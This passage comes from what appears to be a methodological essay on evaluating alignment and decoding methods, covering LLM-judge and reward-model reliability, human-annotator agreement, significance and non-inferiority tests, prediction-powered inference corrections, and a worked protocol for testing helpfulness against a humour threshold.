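GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20 barely changed with the multiplier, although the dedicated models' scores did. To explain this, the researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgement of quality. They therefore recommend using the dedicated models to measure the trade-off and check the constraint, with GPT as an additional measure of overall quality.

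Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. GPT-4o-mini's judgments did show improvements in harmlessness when they raised the multiplier for the token-level methods, most consistently for CD-Q, so it could detect at least some changes in harmlessness. Perhaps the changes in best-of-20 were too small for it to detect, or affected only the reward models' scores.

A high correlation may also be partly correct, because some steering methods produce confused text, which is unhelpful and may be unsafe. Careful human raters might therefore give correlated scores too. Human ratings of the same replies would be needed to tell whether 0.73 is too high or 0.13 is too low.

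A judge asked for several scores may not assess each property separately. Ajayi and Mitra had a judge rate jokes on four dimensions, including incongruity and punchline, hoping to bring out differences. The judge gave most jokes nearly the same pattern of scores, and 88.5% of the totals were exactly 70 out of 100. For 30.8% of headlines, every joke got the same total.

### Independent scores can still be wrong

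Dedicated reward models are useful evaluators because each one scores a single property, takes little compute to run on thousands of replies, and can give the same reply the same score every time. Unlike a pairwise verdict, this score can also be averaged and compared with a threshold.

But a low correlation shows only that the two scores differ, not that either is accurate. The outputs of two random number generators would also have a correlation close to zero. Dai and colleagues trained the dedicated models on separate rankings, so their scores would differ whether or not they measured the properties well.

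A more serious objection is that the evaluators are closely related to the reward and cost models that LARA optimises against. Those models were trained on BeaverTails, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harm. The evaluators come from the Safe RLHF project, which shares an annotation method and several researchers with BeaverTails. The test prompts also come from BeaverTails.

Suppose the annotators on both projects tended to miss dangerous errors in medical doses because they weren't doctors. LARA's cost model would learn to treat such errors as harmless, and so would the evaluator. Best-of-20 could then select a confident reply with the wrong dose, and the evaluator would score it as harmless. Testing on more prompts wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both models would make it every time.

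The paper calls its evaluators "gold" models, a term that may suggest more authority than they have. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation, the gold model defined quality, so it was correct by construction. Here, the gold models approximate human judgement, like the models they are used to check. Using them is still better than evaluating a method with the scores it optimised, because a separately trained network won't share every error.

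GPT-4o-mini separates the properties badly, but it is still a useful check because it wasn't trained on the same preference rankings in the same way, so its errors are likely to be different. Both evaluators gave Safe RLHF the best overall trade-off, so that result doesn't depend only on models from Safe RLHF's own project. Their results differed on how the multiplier affects best-of-20, so the evidence for that effect is much weaker.

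Humour is harder to evaluate. The usual scorer is a joke classifier that several papers optimise against, so also using it as the evaluator would reward any text it misclassifies as a joke. A general judge avoids this problem but has the weaknesses found in the oogiri study.

### Rating one property at a time

People also agree more often when they judge the properties separately. In the Safe RLHF project, annotators agreed on 69.00% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness, but on 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

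| What annotators compared | Agreement | Agreement corrected for chance | Best possible match with one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 | 81% |
| Harmlessness | 66.53% | 0.33 | 79% |
| Overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 | 74% |

The last two columns are calculated from the agreement rates, assuming that annotators chose between two replies and that each choice was equally common. The final column uses the same formula as the ceiling for humour.

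An example from Dai and colleagues shows why asking for one overall preference can lead annotators to disagree. Someone asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal consequences, and the other gives a fuller and better-organised answer. The second reply is more helpful in the narrow sense of following the request, but it is also more harmful. Annotators who rate helpfulness and harm separately can easily agree on both. If they have to choose one better reply, they must also decide how much harm a gain in helpfulness justifies, and they may weigh this differently.

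An overall score from a model judge, such as the one in the ARGS protocol, has the same ambiguity. A reader can't tell from a higher score which quality improved, which is what they most need to know about a constrained method. It is therefore better to ask about each quality separately, although the results from GPT-4o-mini and the joke judges show that a judge may still fail to tell the qualities apart.

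Even with separate questions, annotators disagreed on almost a third of comparisons. A judge that matched individual annotators 75% of the time on harmlessness would be close to the ceiling of 79%, but 75% could be a poor result on a property that is easier to judge.

When people and GPT-4 compared the models of Dai and colleagues on each property, they agreed that the final model had improved on both but differed on by how much. GPT-4 was therefore reasonably reliable for judging whether the model had improved, but less so for judging the size of the improvement. The size matters when a method gains on one property and loses on the other, because a judge that overstates the gain or understates the loss can make the method seem worthwhile when it isn't.

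Reward models and GPT-4 can also disagree about which method is better. In the 2026 tests of VC-Soup, the reward scores and GPT-4's win rates did not fully agree. Such a disagreement could mean that the method exploited errors in the reward model, that GPT-4 misjudged the property, or that the two measured different things under the same name. Human ratings of that property alone would help show which explanation is right.

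## Designing a comparison that can support the claim

The claim "method A is more helpful than method B while still meeting the humour threshold" has two parts that need separate tests, because a single win-tie rate can't support both.

### One test for helpfulness, another for humour

For helpfulness, a superiority test has to show that A wins more comparisons against B than it loses, by a wider margin than chance would explain. For humour, the share of A's replies that people find funny enough only has to reach a required rate, regardless of B's rate, so a one-sided test against a shortfall is sufficient.

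Suppose the required rate is 50% and a researcher checks 300 replies, one per prompt. If the true rate were exactly 50%, the observed rate would have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. To keep the risk of passing an inadequate method at 5%, the observed rate has to be 1.645 standard errors above the requirement:

$$0.5 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} \approx 0.547$$

To pass this test, a method needs an observed rate of at least 55%, or 165 of the 300 replies. A method could have an observed rate of 52% whether or not its true rate meets the requirement. A method with a true rate of exactly 50%, the level the SITAlign researchers aimed for, would fail about 95% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a method needs a true rate of about 57%. With 1,200 replies, an observed rate of 52.4% would be enough to pass.

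Neither test needs the stricter standard that running two tests often calls for, because A has to pass both. If A is no more helpful than B, A will wrongly pass the helpfulness test at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass the humour test as well cannot raise that rate. But requiring both also makes good methods fail more often. If the results are independent, a method with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 64% chance of passing both.

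Sometimes the claim is that A is no less funny than B. Researchers often support such claims with a difference that is not statistically significant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that this result can come from two equal methods or from a sample that is too small. The claim needs a non-inferiority test, in which the whole confidence interval must exclude any loss larger than a margin set in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allowed a loss of 3 points but acknowledges that this margin was chosen after seeing the data. This makes a pass less convincing, because a large enough margin will always produce one.

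Such tests can need thousands of prompts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates that showing two models to be equal within two points takes at least 2,164 questions on the benchmark MMLU and 749 on GPQA. GPQA needs fewer because the two models' results differ on only 4.8% of its questions, against 14% for MMLU. Two decoding methods may differ on far more prompts. If 12% of comparisons are ties, the methods differ on the other 88%. By the same kind of calculation, ruling out a net loss of 5 points would take about 2,200 prompts, even if the methods are equally funny.

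### Correcting for the judge's errors

The 54.7% figure assumes that whoever assesses the replies is always right. A model judge makes mistakes, but a researcher can measure them by having people assess a small sample of the same replies.

Leave ties aside, and let $\theta$ be the share of prompts on which people would prefer A. Let $q_1$ be the share of A's true wins that the judge reports as wins, and $q_0$ the share of A's true losses that it reports as losses. The judge's reported win rate $p$ combines true wins that it recognises with losses that it mistakes for wins:

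$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true win rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Each of the three judges below gives a win rate of 60%.

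| Accuracy on A's true wins | Accuracy on A's true losses | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 83% |

In the second row, A truly wins on 50 of every 100 prompts. The judge correctly labels 45 of those wins but also labels 15 of the 50 losses as wins, so the measured win rate is 60%. All three judges have an average accuracy of 80%, so a single agreement figure is not enough to correct a win rate.

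If the judge errs against both methods at the same rate, its errors shrink a real lead but can't create one, since two equally good methods still get 50% each. The rates become unequal when the judge favours something that one method does more often, such as writing longer replies, and this can create a false lead.

### How much the correction costs

The researcher has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected win rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

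$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts that only the judge assessed, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of true wins and losses in the human sample. Take the judge with accuracies of 90% and 70%, 300 judged prompts, and a human sample with 100 wins and 100 losses. The uncorrected 60% appears to have a margin of error of 5.5 points. The corrected 50% has one of 12.9 points, and even an unlimited number of judged prompts would reduce it only to 8.9.

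The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.9 points, so using the judge has made the estimate less precise. The formula uses the labels to measure the judge's errors, but not to estimate directly which method won. Lee and colleagues show that, with equal error rates and a large human sample, the corrected judge can beat human labels alone only if its accuracy is above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

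The same problem affects the humour test. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a required true rate into the rate the judge must report, then add a margin for uncertainty in the judge's accuracy. If the 90%/70% judge assesses humour, a true rate of 50% corresponds to a reported 60%. With the same sample sizes as before, the method would need a reported rate of about 66.5% to pass. A researcher who ignored the judge's errors would pass the method at a reported 54.7%, when the true rate might be only 41%.

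### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, makes better use of the human labels by subtracting the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample from its average on the large set of prompts. If the judge's average is 60% on the large set, and on the sample it is 62% while the human average is 52%, the corrected estimate is 50%. The method doesn't need separate accuracy rates for wins and losses, and it handles ties because each result can count as 0, ½ or 1.

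A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge contributes:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{people}} + g\,\big(\bar J_{\text{large}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

The first term is the average human result on the sample, and the two $\bar J$ terms are the judge's averages on the large set and the sample. The weight $g$ is higher for a more accurate judge and close to 0 for a useless one, which leaves the human result almost unchanged. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the basic version has a smaller variance than the accuracy-rate formula in large samples. The table applies their formulas to the 90%/70% judge, with a true win rate of 50% and 200 human labels.

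| Estimate | Margin with 300 more prompts judged | Margin with unlimited prompts judged |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Accuracy-rate formula | 12.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.2 points | 6.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 6.1 points | 5.5 points |

The judge does help with PPI++, but only modestly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

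$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

Here $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of prompts with human labels, $N$ is the total number of prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's results and people's. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so the 200 labels are worth about 258, and could never be worth more than 320. Arawjo recommends, based on simulations, aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using a judge below 0.2. In the *oogiri* study, the best correlation between a model's humour ratings and people's was 0.27, which gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.07. On that evidence, people rather than a model should test whether the humour threshold is met.

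The accuracy-rate formula still has one advantage: it remains valid when the human sample and the test prompts have different true win rates, as long as the judge's accuracy rates are the same on both, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the test prompts. Newer versions of prediction-powered inference relax other requirements. For example, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) allows researchers to choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes.

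A judge's scores need correcting even when they agree closely with people's. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings from uncorrected scores were most common when agreement was "almost perfect", around 0.8 to 0.9. A judge with a small, consistent bias and little random error can agree closely with people and still give the same wrong answer every time.

Each method also needs its own correction for the judge's errors if researchers compare it with a common baseline. Suppose A and B both have a reported win rate of 60%, but the judge correctly identifies 80% of A's wins and 80% of its losses, compared with 90% of B's wins and 70% of its losses. Correcting both with A's rates would give 67% each, which is right for A, but B's true win rate is 50%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case among biology questions, where a shared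 correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Comparing A directly with B needs only one correction.

### When bias can be separated from quality

Human labels can correct a judge's bias without anyone knowing its cause. Researchers often try a cheaper method, fitting a statistical model to the judge's verdicts that includes a term for reply length. Xu and colleagues prove that this can't work without a further assumption. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ are

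$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

where $\theta$ is now a reply's quality, $x$ its length, $c$ the judge's bias towards length, and $\kappa$ its bias towards the first position. As with elaborate replies, shifting credit between quality and $c$ leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, and more data doesn't help. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and gained no information about $c$.

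Position bias can be measured by presenting the same pair of responses in both orders, because their positions change while the difference in quality stays the same.

To test whether a judge favours longer replies, a researcher can compare short and long versions of the same content. If model A's replies are longer than model B's and beat them 60% of the time, the researcher could pad B's replies to a similar length without adding content, then have the judge compare each padded reply with its original. If the padded versions also win about 60% of the time, length alone could explain A's lead. Xu and colleagues could estimate the length bias when their data included two versions of each answer, and more comparisons made the estimate more precise.

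Researchers can also use a few trusted labels to check whether a length correction helps. In Xu and colleagues' tests with 10 or more labels, no correction passed this check when length was a genuine sign of quality. But even with 40 labels, only 59% of helpful corrections passed.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

As the SITAlign experiments showed, a fair comparison needs more than one setting per method. Sweeping the thresholds or weights gives each method a curve of helpfulness against humour. If method A's curve lies above method B's, A is more helpful at every level of humour. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much humour the user wants.

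The measured points for A and B rarely have exactly the same humour rate. But B can reach any point on the straight line between two of its settings by choosing between them at random, so researchers can compare A with that line.

Both axes have sampling error, so a setting may appear to lie on the frontier by chance. Arawjo's software resamples both measures together and labels each setting as on the frontier, dominated by another setting, or ambiguous. Picking the best-looking settings from the results adds another source of error. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* compared 24 models and corrected its tests for all 276 possible pairs, because the researchers had chosen which pairs to highlight after seeing the results.

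The methods should also use similar amounts of computation. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) matched computation and reported both average reward and win rates, which can rank methods differently. With one Llama model on HH-RLHF, best-of-2 had a higher average reward than greedy decoding from the starting model, yet the paper's new method beat best-of-2 slightly more often than it beat greedy decoding (64% against 62%).

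### Keeping the evaluator separate

The model used to choose the threshold should not also be used to evaluate the method. Suppose a researcher tries ten thresholds, each with a true humour rate of 48%, and keeps the one that the judge rates highest on 300 prompts. If the ten results are independent, the best will score about 52% on average. Testing that threshold on new prompts removes this advantage, but it doesn't expose mistakes that the judge makes every time. The final test therefore needs an evaluator, preferably human, that was not used to choose the threshold or steer the text.

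A judge that ranks replies well may still put the pass mark in the wrong place. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference submissions. Direct ratings and a ranking based on pairwise comparisons correlated about equally with human scores. But at a fixed pass mark of 6 out of 10, the direct ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below it, compared with 66.4% for the ranking. On the full set of submissions, direct ratings did slightly better once each method's pass mark was moved to match the true rejection rate. Researchers using a humour scale should therefore set the judge's pass mark with human labels, on prompts outside the final test.

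### A worked protocol

The following design tests whether A is more helpful than B and whether at least half of A's replies are funny enough. The sample sizes and results are invented.

1. Before generating any replies, write down both requirements, the tests and the judge's instructions.
2. Collect 1,300 prompts for which a joke would be welcome. Set aside 300 for development and 1,000 for the final test.
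3. On the development prompts, sweep A's thresholds and B's weights, and plot both curves. For each method, choose the most helpful setting with a humour rate of around 60%, which leaves room for chance. Have people check a sample of the replies at this stage too.
4. Generate one reply per method to each test prompt, with the same base model and length limit.
5. Have a judge that played no part in steering the text or choosing the settings compare the two replies for helpfulness in both orders, with ties allowed. If the verdicts contradict each other, count the result as a tie. In a separate call for each reply, ask only whether it is funny enough.
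6. Draw 300 of the test prompts at random. Have three people answer the same questions about these replies without knowing which method wrote them, and take the majority answer.

The sixth step needs 2,700 human judgements, because three people each make one comparison and two humour ratings for every prompt. At a minute each, the judgements take 45 hours. Suppose the results are as follows, with ties in helpfulness counted as half a win.

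| | A's helpfulness against B | A's replies that are funny enough |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, on the 700 prompts without human labels | 60% | 70% |
| Judge, on the 300 prompts with human labels | 61% | 69% |
| People, on the same 300 prompts | 56% | 57% |
| Squared correlation between judge and people | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Final estimate | 55.6% | 57% |
| One-sided 95% lower bound | 52.0% | 52.3% |

The judge is good enough to use for helpfulness. PPI++ gives it a weight of about 0.44, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 417 human labels, though only 300 were collected. The lower bound is above 50%, so A passes. The judge is too weak to use for humour, so that estimate relies on human labels alone. People found 171 of the 300 replies funny enough, more than the 165 required, so A passes this test too. The judge's uncorrected figures would have overstated A's humour rate by 13 points.

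The report should give the wins, ties and losses from both the judge and people, and the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the replies. It should also include B's humour rate, because B may have given up helpfulness to be funnier than necessary. Readers need the full curves, the average length of the replies and the computation each method used. To repeat the test, they also need to know the judge's exact version and instructions, and how the researchers chose the human sample.

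If people had found only 160 of the 300 replies funny enough, A would have failed the humour test, even though 160 is more than half. The researchers could then report that A was more helpful than B, but not that it met the humour threshold.
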